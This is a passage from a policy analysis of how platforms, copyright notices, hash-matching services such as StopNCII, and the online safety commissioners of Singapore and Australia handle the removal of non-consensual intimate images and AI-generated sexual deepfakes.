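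IMDA attributes the improvement to naming the problem in its first report. That is plausible, but after only two rounds of tests, luck or a change in the posts testers chose could also explain it. The tests covered many kinds of harmful content, so platforms may handle intimate images better or worse than the table suggests. The companies could answer much of this from their own records, but Facebook, Instagram and YouTube told the regulator they could not supply Singapore figures on how well or how quickly they handled user reports. YouTube said it did not collect the data from its in-app reporting system.

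### Why the copyright route worked

In the United States, a platform that hosts an infringing file can owe the copyright owner damages unless it removes the file promptly after a valid notice. Section 230 does not protect platforms from copyright claims. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls the damages "potentially ruinous" for a site with millions of uploads. In 2024, a woman who reported a nude picture of herself to X as non-consensual had no comparable legal threat, and X risked no federal penalty for ignoring her.

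The audit cannot prove that liability caused the difference. The copyright form asked for more information, including a street address, and X was receiving more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, so it probably had staff and software ready for them. But companies set up those systems because ignoring copyright notices is expensive. Li, the lead researcher, concludes in Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

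It is less clear how far this applies to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Any copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores a notice, and thousands have the money and motive to do so. A victim whose report is ignored has to rely on the FTC, and a company that thinks the FTC is unlikely to act has much less reason to remove content quickly than one that expects a film studio to sue.

The copyright notice is a workaround that doesn't help many of the people who need it. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, who may be the abuser. Sexual deepfakes are even harder to remove this way, because the person shown does not own the AI's output. If the New Jersey girl took her own beach photo, she might argue that the fake copies part of it, but if a friend took it, the friend would have to make that argument. Someone whose voice was cloned to say words they never recorded has an even weaker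 claim.

Sending a notice can also reveal a woman's address to a stalker who posted the content. In the audit, X sent each uploader the full complaint, which includes the sender's name and street address.

On the wider web, copyright notices work slowly or not at all. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, tracked 70,502 links to intimate images that people had reported as infringing copyright. It took the links from Lumen, a Harvard archive of removal notices, and checked each one daily for up to 61 days after the report. Only about 4% of the pages disappeared within 48 hours, and more than half were still up when the checks ended. Google took a median of more than 11 days to drop the links from its search results.

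Lumen gets its notices from platforms such as Google, and Li and colleagues had no record of whether the victims had also written to the sites themselves, so the 4% does not measure how often sites complied with notices they received. Most of the notices also came from people who sell sexual content and were protecting their income. Only 50 of the 1,564 notices concerned private images, and Google acted on those much faster, dropping 58% of the links by the third day and 87% within a week. The sites that appeared most often in complaints about private images were nearly all small by the standards of the adult industry, though each had more than a million visits a month. Ten of the worst thirteen had a copyright form, but it is not known whether anyone read the submissions.

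A 48-hour law has the same problem with these sites. The FTC can threaten a penalty, but operators with no American office or assets may ignore it. If Google removes a link, an employer at least can't find the picture by searching the victim's name on Google.

### False notices

The copyright half of the Michigan audit is also evidence about false reports. The notices named nonexistent women with randomly generated addresses as the senders, and it is doubtful that anyone can own the copyright in an AI-generated image. X still removed all 25 pictures and suspended five accounts. Someone who wanted to silence another person could have sent the same notices. A very short message failed because X asked for more information, so the company checked that notices were complete, but it does not seem to have checked whether they were true.

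Search engines receive too many notices for people to read. Between January and June 2026, Bing received copyright requests covering about 255 million links, roughly 16 a second, and accepted 99.71% of them, according to Microsoft. The high acceptance rate might mean that nearly all the requests were justified, since big rights holders use software that finds real copies. It might equally mean that Bing's software approves almost anything in the correct format.

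Some false copyright notices come from victims. Li and colleagues found a few reports about deepfakes in the Lumen database, although copyright law almost never gives the person in a deepfake a claim. They were probably using the only form they could find. It would be unfair to count these victims as abusers of the system, and harsher penalties for mistaken copyright claims would fall on them too.

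The argument that short legal deadlines, such as India's two-hour rule, lead platforms to remove too much rests mainly on incentives. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require companies to publish how many reports they receive or reject. In May 2026, Techdirt asked them to publish both numbers voluntarily by the end of the year, along with the average time to removal and the number of posts they later restored. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether false reports are common.

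### The objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The act penalises platforms only for leaving images up, so even a small risk of a penalty favours removal. If a moderator thinks a report has only a 1% chance of leading to the maximum penalty, keeping the post up still costs the company about $530 on average, while removing it costs almost nothing. The act provides no counter-notice, so the uploader cannot force a second look, and Congress set no penalty for lying in a request.

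Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that she worries most about trans people, sex workers whose content is consensual, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump lent some support to the last worry when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved another bill, on reporting deepfakes for removal. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that senators raised similar concerns about it but thought they could resolve them before a full vote.

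Supporters of fast removal can reply that a moderator recognises a nude at a glance, and so should be able to reject a false report about a restaurant review or a campaign speech in seconds. If a report is true, each hour of delay adds to the harm. Most people who upload a fake nude have no legitimate interest in keeping it up, whereas someone who posts a film clip may have a right to quote the film.

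This reply is strong for an ordinary sexual deepfake of a private person, but much weaker when a picture's lawfulness depends on something the moderator cannot see.

### Hard cases

The act does not cover a cartoon of a naked president or a realistic deepfake of him fully clothed, but he could have a realistic fake nude removed even if it was meant as a joke. That loses some political speech, but satirists have plenty of other ways to mock a politician, and an exception for jokes would also help any schoolboy who made a fake nude and said he was joking. The practical danger is that a hurried moderator may also remove pictures the act does not cover, such as the cartoon, and nothing in the act would make the platform put them back.

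News reporting poses a harder problem. Suppose a newspaper posts a photograph on X of guards humiliating a naked prisoner whose face is visible. The newspaper's own website is probably exempt, but its post on X is not. If the prisoner asks for removal, many people would say he should get it, although the picture is evidence of a crime. If a senator asks X to remove a nude selfie that he sent to an intern, the public interest in keeping it up is stronger and he would get less sympathy. The act's exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal duty. A counter-notice would not help, since both men could truthfully say that they had not consented to publication. Only an exception to the removal duty would solve the problem, and someone would then have to decide within 48 hours what counts as news.

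The main weakness in the claim that intimate images are easy to recognise is that consent isn't visible. An adult performer's own video looks the same whether she posted it or an ex-partner stole it. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires the information specified in the act, none of which proves that the sender is the woman in the picture. A stalker who poses as a performer could therefore get her work removed and deprive her of the income from it. If her account is verified, the platform can easily reduce this risk by treating a report in her name against her own account as suspicious and messaging the account, which would usually settle the matter.

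Bad-faith reports by rivals fit the same pattern. A baker has little to fear from a competitor, because pictures of cakes don't meet the definition, but a rival performer, a former business partner or an anti-pornography campaigner can do real damage to someone who lawfully posts nudity. False reports are therefore a small problem for most users and possibly a large one for sex workers, artists, and people who post about breastfeeding or gender transition. An overall error rate would hide this difference, because a platform that wrongly removed only 1% of reported images could still be removing one performer's pictures every week.

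### Safeguards

Requiring a sworn statement with each report would probably stop few liars, and it would add to the burden on victims. American copyright notices already include such a statement, yet the Michigan team got 25 posts removed on behalf of women it had invented. The threat of perjury frightens people whom the police can find, which includes most victims but not most people who create a throwaway account to send a false report. Reporting is already hard on victims. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), which studied how victims report intimate images, concludes that platforms' practices compound the harm.

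Penalties for false reports can harm genuine victims, depending on how they are designed. Copyright law lets an uploader sue a person who knowingly makes a false claim. If the same right applied to intimate images, an abusive ex-partner could threaten to sue the victim, insisting that she had agreed to the posting. The European rule is safer because it suspends only people who frequently send unfounded notices, so a victim is not suspended for a single honest mistake. A persistent liar can still get around a suspension by repeatedly opening new accounts.

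Platforms need to tell uploaders why a post was removed, because people who don't know the reason cannot object. The notice should identify the post and the rule but leave out the reporter's contact details, which the copyright procedure passes on. The uploader of a fake nude will usually guess who complained, but he does not need her contact details. The platform should also save the evidence before notifying the uploader, since he may delete everything once he knows.

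Copying the counter-notice from copyright law would be a mistake, because it would bring back the delays that removal laws exist to avoid. Under that procedure, the platform restores the material 10 to 14 business days after the uploader objects, unless the complainant has gone to court. An anonymous abuser could object in five minutes, and the victim would then have two weeks to find a lawyer and sue a person whose name she does not know.

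Hiding the image first and reviewing it afterwards deals better with both errors. Li and colleagues suggest an intermediate status in which nobody can see the content until someone has decided whether it stays. Let p be the share of reports that are true, V the harm to a victim for each hour that an abusive image stays visible, and U the harm to an uploader for each hour that a lawful one stays hidden. Hiding on receipt does less harm than waiting if pV > (1 − p)U, or equivalently if p > U/(U + V). If each hour harms the victim 20 times as much as the uploader, hiding does less harm even when only 5% of reports are true. If the two harms are equal, more than half the reports must be true.

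A ratio of 20 seems, if anything, too low for a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl. The ratio is much closer to one for a performer who relies on the post to pay rent, and false reports are probably more common in such cases too. The platform should therefore check reports against verified adult accounts before hiding anything, provided the check takes an hour or two and not a week.

Even temporary hiding loses a post much of its audience, for the same reason that late removal fails victims. If views halve every 24 hours, a news photograph restored after 48 hours has lost three quarters of the views it would have received from the time it was hidden, and with the Twitter half-life it has lost nearly all of them. The review therefore needs a deadline as well. A sensible rule would hide the image within an hour or two of a complete report and have a person decide within a day. It would restore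 the post only if the uploader showed that the person pictured had agreed, that the picture fell outside the definition, or that an exception applied. The European Union goes further and lets users take a platform's decision to an outside body.

Checking any of these rules requires figures on both how often platforms leave abuse up too long and how often they remove legitimate content. Techdirt expects platforms to publish their average removal time only if it is under 48 hours, so a regulator would have to demand the figures or collect its own. IMDA's testers already send platforms true reports and time the response, and they could also send false reports to test for wrongful removals.

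## Stopping copies from being uploaded again

One removal rarely ends a case, because people who saved the picture can post it again from new accounts. In 2025, women who contacted the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service that asks websites to take images down, had an average of 10.9 images each. SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, reported 20,841 images that year, up from 15,518 in 2024, and websites removed 94% of them, according to its *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). The 94% figure counts removals at the time of reporting, so it does not show how many images were posted again.

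The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove known identical copies, but this duty does not cover later uploads. The usual technical solution is hash matching, in which a platform compares each new upload with a list of fingerprints of known abusive images. Blocking a match at upload prevents anyone from viewing that copy, whereas even a short removal deadline leaves time for people to see it.

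### From the victim's phone to the platform

Suppose an ex-partner has made a fake nude of a woman and threatens to post it. She can go to StopNCII.org, a free tool that Meta and SWGfL developed for adults, and select the picture on her phone. Software on the phone computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that the phone sends only the hash, not the picture. She needs no lawyer and does not have to give her name or the ex-partner's.

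SWGfL adds the hash to a list it shares with participating platforms, which compare it with users' uploads. A match does not oblige a platform to act. According to the service's *FAQ*, the platform reviews the matching picture and acts if it breaks the platform's own policy. The victim can check the status of her case with a case number and a PIN, but nobody can recover either if she loses it. Updates may take three to five days.

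She can do all this before the ex-partner posts anything, when the American removal duty cannot yet help her.

### Counting the bits that differ

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark. *Perceptual hashing technology*, an explainer by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example in which software checks whether each part of a picture is brighter or darker than average and records the results as a string of 25 ones and zeros.

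Meta's PDQ algorithm produces a 256-bit hash. It shrinks the picture, breaks it down into 256 wave patterns, from broad to fine, and writes a 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median and a 0 for the others. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, so their distance is 1.

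A resized copy of the fake nude might differ from the original in 12 of the 256 bits. An unrelated picture should differ in about 128, because two unrelated bits agree half the time. The platform picks a threshold between these values and treats anything at or below it as a match. The PDQ specification recommends 31, according to a software package's documentation on pkg.go.dev.

How much moving the threshold matters depends on how many comparisons a platform makes. Suppose it receives 100 million pictures a day and checks each against 2 million hashes, which makes 200 trillion comparisons a day. If each bit of an unrelated picture's hash were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the distance would average 128 with a standard deviation of 8, and the binomial distribution would give the expected number of false matches. The distances for the two copies below are illustrative.

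| Threshold | Resized copy, 12 bits away | Cropped copy, 45 bits away | False matches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Missed | Missed | Practically none |
| 31 | Caught | Missed | Practically none |
| 60 | Caught | Caught | One every five or six years |
| 80 | Caught | Caught | About 190,000 |

At a threshold of 80, the platform would need about 200 full-time moderators just to dismiss false matches, assuming each match took 30 seconds.

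False matches between real pictures become common at a lower threshold than the table suggests, so 60 is a less obvious choice than it looks there. Many nudes show one pale figure in the middle of a darker room, which makes their hashes closer together than chance would predict. Nearly blank pictures are worse, so the PDQ specification recommends discarding hashes with a quality score of 49 or less. There is little public evidence on the error rates. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown, 2022) noted how little public testing there had been and measured the distances for PDQ and other algorithms on a million images, with seven kinds of altered copy.

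Some edits defeat the method at any sensible threshold. Mirroring a picture rearranges its pattern of light and dark, so its hash can look unrelated to the original. A platform can also hash the mirror image of each upload, but this doubles the number of comparisons. Video is a bigger weakness because StopNCII.org hashes videos with MD5, a cryptographic hash, so trimming a second off a clip produces a file that no longer matches. StopNCII.org advises people in its FAQ to hash screenshots of the video as well.

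### Who takes part

By November 2025, people had used StopNCII.org to protect 2 million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, in more than 785,000 cases, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These figures measure demand, not how many uploads platforms have blocked, which would better measure how much the service helps victims.

SWGfL listed 17 participating services at that date, including Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, OnlyFans, Patreon, Bing and Pornhub's owner, Aylo. X had joined since the Michigan audit, in which it left duplicate copies up. YouTube, Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp were not on the list.

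Meta also planned to use StopNCII.org to share hashes of images it had already removed from its own apps. That would help victims who had never heard of StopNCII.org, because reporting a picture to Instagram could also lead to it being blocked on Reddit.

Pictures of people under 18 go to a separate service called Take It Down, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, launched in 2022. The service shares its name with the later federal act but is voluntary. It too turns the images into hashes, which participating companies use to find and remove copies. It received more than 166,000 hashes in 2024, according to Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. Eligibility depends on the person's age in the picture, so the New Jersey girl, who was 14 in hers, would still use Take It Down as an adult.

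### Why new fakes get through

Hash lists were designed to stop copies of one original, such as a leaked photograph. With a nudification tool, an abuser can make another fake in seconds, and it will have a different hash. If a victim has hashed ten fakes, those hashes will not match an eleventh that shows her in a different pose.

Two fakes made from the same photograph may have fairly similar hashes, because the tool usually keeps the face, posture and background. A loose threshold could catch both, but it might also block the innocent original, which shares those features. For example, a threshold that catches a second fake of the New Jersey girl might also block her own beach photo. How often this would happen appears to be unknown, but the risk is a good reason to have a person check matches before the platform deletes anything.

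Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out that the victim also needs a copy of the picture to hash it. A girl outside the group chat may not have one, and StopNCII.org does not accept images from friends acting for her. A screenshot will do if she removes the borders. Some victims do not know that a picture exists. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a campaigner says that women who now suspect they were drugged and raped are searching the internet for images of the assault.

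StopNCII.org does not work on encrypted services, and platforms that have not joined can ignore its list. The small pornography sites that attract most complaints about private images have the least reason to join. Both services accept only nude or sexual images, so people cannot use them against a cloned voice or a fake video of themselves shouting a slur. StopNCII.org counts images of people in underwear, so it covers some pictures that the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out.

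### Is there a duty to match?

American law does not require platforms to stop intimate images from being uploaded again. Even with child sexual abuse material, the reporting law does not require platforms to look for it, though they must report any they know about to NCMEC, as Shehan (2026), who works at NCMEC, told senators in March.

EU law bans general monitoring obligations, so platforms cannot be required to screen every upload for anything illegal. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in an Austrian politician's case against Facebook, that national courts may order a platform to remove content identical to a post they have found unlawful, whoever uploads it. A victim would have to go to court to get such an order, which would cause delays.

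Britain has gone furthest. In its *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, the regulator Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images, using a list at least as good as StopNCII.org's. Under its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the measure applies to pornography sites, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly British users if they are at high risk of intimate image abuse, and to large services at medium risk.

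These services should check both new uploads and the pictures already on their sites. When a platform finds an abusive image that is missing from the platform's hash list, it should take reasonable steps to add its hash. In effect, a single report then protects the victim against later copies on that platform, which is most of what a stay-down duty would do.

Ofcom treats a hash as "verified" only if somebody confirmed that the image was abusive when adding the hash to the list. Nobody at StopNCII.org sees the pictures, so its hashes are presumably unverified. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should review the picture. It may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) adds that platforms that tune their matching to catch more copies will probably need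 more human review.

The review on first match is an important safeguard because one mistaken entry on a shared list can wrongly block material on many sites. A stalker could, for example, hash a performer's lawful videos and photographs. But a moderator who reviews them cannot tell whether she consented. Platforms should remove a hash once they decide that it does not represent abuse, though the performer first has to persuade one of them.

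The measure covers only content that users share publicly, so it does not reach a school group chat. It is also a recommendation. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* describes the codes as measures that companies can take to comply with their legal duties, and a company may choose another method. In practice the choice is narrow, because in September Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until the end of that month to install hash matching or prove that another method worked equally well, and warned of fines under the Online Safety Act. It opened an enforcement programme at the same time and does not appear to have published results yet. On 16 November it set out stricter rules on child sexual abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

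### Taking the picture out of search results

If a site refuses to remove a picture, a search engine can still stop showing it, which is called de-indexing. Google's *Transparency Report* explains, in connection with child abuse material, that the company can remove a page from its results but cannot control the page. Anyone with the link can still open it, and other search engines may still list it. De-indexing mainly protects the victim from people who search for her name.

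Victims normally have to report each web address, and the picture reappears in search results when someone posts it at a new one. Hash matching removes the need for repeated reports because the search engine can recognise the picture wherever it appears. Bing already uses StopNCII.org's list. Google announced in September 2025 that its search engine would use it too, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025), but SWGfL did not yet list Google as a partner two months later. Ofcom also recommends hash matching for search services, and its guidance envisages that they may lower a page in the results instead of removing it.

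### Matching the face instead

Face matching would catch the new fakes that hashes miss. Software converts a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and two pictures of the same person produce similar templates even if the pose and background differ. A platform with a template of the New Jersey girl's face could recognise a fake that nobody had reported, even if she had no copy of it and did not know it existed.

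Errors are much harder to control, because many people look alike. Suppose 100,000 victims enrol and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. A platform that receives 100 million pictures of faces a day would then get 10 million false matches a day. If it compared only pictures that a nudity detector had flagged, and these were 1% of uploads, it would still get 100,000 false matches a day.

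Searching for one victim's face reduces other people's privacy, because the platform has to make a template of every face it checks, including those of people who never agreed to it. The same system could track a protester or a stalker's target. European data protection law allows companies to process biometric data for identification only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent, which a platform could get from the victim but not from every stranger in its users' pictures. Leaked templates would also do more damage than leaked PDQ hashes, which reveal little about the person in the image. Someone with a stolen template and an ordinary photograph of a woman could discover that she is on a list of abuse victims.

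Victims who enrolled would also lose some of the anonymity that StopNCII.org gives them, because the platform would have to check that the face was theirs. Otherwise, an abuser could enrol a performer's face and have all her work blocked. A limited version might still be worth offering to people whom abusers target repeatedly. The platform would check only images that a nudity detector had flagged, delete every template that did not match, and have a person review any matches. Ofcom's measure does not include any form of face matching.

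## Public commissioners who can order removal

Victims who rely on removal deadlines and hash lists have to deal with companies. In some countries they can instead report the abuse to a commissioner, a public official or body that can order platforms or users to act. Reporting is free, and victims do not need a lawyer or have to know who posted the image.

Australia created the first such office in 2015. In South Korea, a state centre finds and removes images for victims, but another authority issues the binding orders. Singapore has the newest system. Its Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025, partly because victims found the existing channels complex and expensive, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act*. The act created the Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026.

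### What Singapore's Commission covers

The Commission initially covered five harms. The Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) sets out where victims of each must go first.

| Harm | What it means | Where the victim starts |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image abuse | Sharing, offering or advertising someone's intimate images without consent | The Commission |
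| Image-based child abuse | Sharing, offering or advertising sexual, violent or abusive images of a child under 16 | The Commission |
| Doxxing | Publishing someone's identifying details with the intention of harming them | The Commission |
| Online harassment | Sharing threatening, abusive, insulting, sexual or indecent material about someone, or sending it to them | The platform, then the Commission if it has not responded adequately within 24 hours |
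| Online stalking | Repeated unwanted contact | The platform, then the Commission if it has not responded adequately within 24 hours |

Sexual deepfakes count as intimate images under the *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (LawPlayer's copy, 2025), which gives the example of a realistic AI-generated video of a person in a sexual act. The definition also covers images of genitals or a woman's breasts covered by underwear, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out. The definition excludes images that no reasonable person would believe show the victim, such as her face pasted on a cartoon.

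Some abusive fakes fall outside this definition. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, which are arguably not underwear. A fake nude with a prominent "AI-generated" label might also not be believable enough to qualify. Both could still be harassment, but the victim then has to report them to the platform first. If views have a half-life of 24 hours, half the remaining views happen before the Commission will take her report.

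Victims of other AI-generated abuse will have to wait longer. The act defines eight more harms that the government will bring in gradually. One of them, inauthentic material abuse, covers realistic fake audio or video of someone's words or conduct, so it would cover a fake video of a person shouting a slur. It also covers fakes in which the victim does not appear, such as a picture of a car hitting a pedestrian, edited to show the victim's number plate. Another, online impersonation, covers pretending to be the victim. Until these take effect, a person whose voice or face is cloned for a non-sexual fake can use the Commission only if the fake amounts to one of the first five harms.

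### From report to order

The victim reports on the Commission's website, describing what happened and providing material such as links, screenshots or the images themselves. She must be a citizen or permanent resident of Singapore or have another connection that the regulations recognise. A parent can report for a child under 18, and an adult victim can authorise anyone in writing, such as a friend or a charity, to report for her.

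The Commissioner then decides whether there is "reason to suspect" that one of the harms occurred. The report alone can be enough, and the Commissioner can give an order without hearing the other side. A judge normally needs a hearing, which is why even the fast Dutch case against Grok took five weeks from application to order. The Commissioner may also consider how much harm the material does, whether the poster acted reasonably and whether an order would serve the public interest. Singapore's Commissioner could therefore leave up a news photograph like the one of the humiliated prisoner, which the American act does not allow a platform to do.

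The Commission does not always give an order. Koh (2026), in *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases*, describes two early cases. In one, somebody had posted the phone numbers and photos of two children, and the Commission worked with the platform to remove the posts and suspend the accounts. In the other, somebody had uploaded a victim's intimate video to a pornographic website, and the site removed it after the Commission sent a formal direction. Copyright notices and voluntary hash lists often fail to reach such sites, so the second case is encouraging, though it is only one case.

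The act calls its binding orders directions. The Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex* lists who can receive them and the stronger orders that may follow if the recipient does not comply.

| Recipient | What the Commissioner can order |
|---|---|
| The person who posted the material | Remove it, and refrain from similar conduct |
| The administrator of a group, page or site | Remove the material, close the group, bar an account, or display a notice about past abuse there |
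| Any platform | Block the material or the group for people in Singapore, and restrict or ban an account |
| Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and HardwareZone | The same, plus block identical copies, whole classes of material and the abuser's new accounts, and reduce engagement with a class of material |
| Internet providers | Block a site or group if its administrator or platform has ignored a direction |
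| App stores | Stop distributing the app of a platform that has ignored a direction |

The power over administrators matters most for group chats. Under the act, a person "communicates" an image by making it available to even one other person in Singapore, and a chat group counts as an online location. The act therefore avoids the uncertainty in American law about whether a picture in a private chat has been "published". WhatsApp cannot read encrypted messages, but the administrator of a class chat can see the picture and can usually delete it for everyone. However, the administrator may be the boy who made it, or a 15-year-old who is frightened of an official letter. Deleting the message also does not remove copies that other pupils have saved.

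The power over classes of material could catch some of the new fakes that hash matching misses. The Commissioner identifies a class by a shared feature, such as a username in the tags, a particular term or the place where people post the material. If abusers tag each new fake with the victim's username, the platform can block the next one even though its hash matches nothing. But the same direction would block a friend's supportive post with the same tag, and under the act a direction is not invalid merely because it also covers harmless material.

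The Commissioner can give these wider directions to only six platforms, which do not include Telegram, WhatsApp, Reddit or WeChat. Those four must obey a direction about a specific picture, but the Commissioner cannot order them to block copies of it or the abuser's next account.

### When the recipient ignores an order

Failing to comply with a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime. A company faces a fine of up to S$500,000, plus up to S$50,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. An individual faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both, plus up to S$2,000 a day. Like the American penalties, these fines would matter little to Meta or to a foreign site that never pays them. The Commissioner can also publish the names of those who do not comply.

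Blocking is the stronger threat because it does not require the offender's cooperation. Once an administrator or platform has failed to comply, the Commissioner can order internet providers in Singapore to block the site or group and app stores to stop offering the platform's app. Internet providers that disobey face fines of up to S$250,000, and app stores up to S$500,000. Blocking a large platform would cut off millions of lawful posts, so the Commissioner seems unlikely to do so over one picture. The power is therefore strongest against the sites that do the least good, such as small sites devoted to stolen nudes, where a block loses nothing of value. That is probably how it should be.

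### The six-hour limit

Singapore has a second fast procedure that does not go through the Commission. A victim can send a platform an online harm notice, a written form that describes what happened and where. Twelve platforms have fixed deadlines for dealing with these notices: YouTube, Google Maps Reviews, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp, X, HardwareZone, TikTok, Reddit, Telegram and WeChat. They have six hours for intimate or child abuse images that show exposed genitals, the anal region or a woman's breasts, 24 hours for other intimate or child abuse images, and 48 hours for harassment, doxxing and stalking. Singapore matches its deadlines to how easy the material is to judge more closely than India does.

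Victims enforce these limits through civil claims under the act, according to the Ministry of Law's *Duties of online platforms*, though news reports can give the impression that the Commission does. A platform sued for missing the limit can defend itself by showing that acting in time was not reasonable, or that through no fault of its own it never received the notice. Other platforms only have to respond to notices within a "reasonable" time. The Commissioner sets a separate deadline for each of the Commission's directions.

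In the earlier example, someone posts a fake on Friday evening and the victim reports it on Saturday evening. Removal at the American limit would prevent about 12% of the views, while removal at Singapore's six-hour limit would prevent about 40%. But a victim who gets no response has to go to court to enforce the limit, so she would do much better to report to the Commission.

The government regards the limits as a first step. Chee (2026), in *Govt will work with designated platforms to respond faster to online harms*, reports that Edwin Tong, the law minister, wants to shorten them as platforms get used to the system. Victims currently download the form from the ministry's website, and some have complained about how much they have to fill in. Tong also said that some victims can no longer find the original post, although the picture is still circulating in closed messaging apps. He wants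 platforms to act on any credible report that contains enough to investigate, even if the form is incomplete.

### Identifying and suing the abuser

The Commission can also find out who is behind an account, which otherwise often takes a lawsuit. It can require any platform to hand over identifying information it already has. It can also require the six platforms with extra duties to collect information they lack, for example by refusing to let a user continue until he gives his details. This works only on an abuser who wants to keep the account, since someone who opened it for one post will abandon it.

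The Commissioner can order a platform to keep its records for a year, which helps preserve evidence that removal might otherwise destroy. The maximum fine for a company that ignores such an order is S$10,000, a fiftieth of the maximum for ignoring a direction.

A victim who is considering a lawsuit can apply to the Commissioner for the abuser's identity within 12 months of the harm or of learning about it, whichever is later. The Commissioner must reasonably suspect the person of the abuse before disclosing their identity, and can attach conditions, such as a ban on publishing the name. Breaking these conditions is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison. They help guard against misuse, since a stalker could pose as a victim to learn where a woman lives. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard for unmasking someone, and the act's review procedure covers directions and blocking orders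 but not these disclosures.

The victim can then sue under the new civil claims, or torts. She can sue the person who shared the image, unless he proves that his conduct was reasonable, that he had good grounds to believe she consented, or that he had no reason to suspect the image was intimate. She can also sue an administrator who ran a group in a way that helped the abuse happen, or an administrator or platform that did not respond reasonably to her notice. The court can order them to stop and to pay damages, with a minimum of S$5,000 per image for intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. These are ordinary court cases, with the delays and costs that the Commission avoids, but the image may already be down by then.

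### What "resolved" means

The Commission received about 200 reports in its first 25 days and more than 500 in its first two months. Both totals average about eight a day, so reporting did not drop off after the early publicity. Most reports concerned doxxing and harassment. The published totals do not count deepfakes separately, but Francis Ng, the Commissioner, has spoken about a case of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) that involved AI, in an interview introduced in *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026).

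The government reports that more than 90% have been resolved, but articles differ on what the percentage covers. AsiaOne's *'It's not a numbers thing'* (2026) gives it as a share of "eligible" reports, while Sardar's *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (2026) gives it as a share of reports "referred to platforms". Neither group includes all reports, and neither article gives the group's size. If the Commission referred 450 of 500 reports, a 90% rate would mean that it resolved 81% of everything it received. If it referred 250, it would have resolved 45%. Many reports could be ineligible, because victims of harassment must wait 24 hours and eight of the act's 13 harms are not yet in force.

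"Resolved" is also vague. It could mean that the platform deleted the picture, blocked it in Singapore, suspended the account, or only replied. The act allows the Commissioner to close a report that "has been resolved" but does not define the phrase. None of the figures show how long a case took, which matters most for an image that people mostly see in the first day.

On 23 September, Tong warned against judging the Commission by its case numbers. "It's not better if we can resolve (cases) faster," he said, because the aim should be to prevent the harm and to need the Commission less. He also told reporters that day that even one extra hour online can matter a lot. Both points are reasonable, but a victim whose picture is online now needs it removed quickly. The Commission would settle most of the doubts if it published the median time from report to removal for each harm, and the share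 of images that were still down a month later.

### Australia: a decade of removal notices

*New Agency for Online Safety and Assurance* (2024), by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), cites Australia's eSafety Commissioner as a precedent. According to the paper, eSafety handles abuse of adults, cyberbullying of children, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and intimate images, including threats to share them. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety can give a removal notice to the person who posted an intimate image, the service that carries it or the company that hosts it. The recipient normally has 24 hours to comply. Victims of intimate image abuse can go straight to eSafety, but victims of cyberbullying and adult abuse must first complain to the service and wait 48 hours, twice as long as in Singapore, before eSafety can give a notice. The maximum penalty for ignoring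 a notice is 500 penalty units (A$165,000 at 2025 values), and five times that for a company.

eSafety usually begins with an informal request, which tends to be faster than drafting a notice. It has put its success rate in removing reported intimate images at about 90%. The figure has the same weakness as Singapore's. Many reports come from people whom a blackmailer is threatening, and if the blackmailer has not posted anything, there is nothing to remove. A success rate can therefore cover far fewer cases than the number of reports suggests.

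A commissioner's removal order is less effective when the recipient refuses to comply. Anthony Rotondo posted sexual deepfakes of well-known Australian women on a website. When eSafety ordered him to remove them, he replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. In September 2025, nearly two years after eSafety sued, the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500. The penalty may deter others, but for the women the process was no faster than any other lawsuit.

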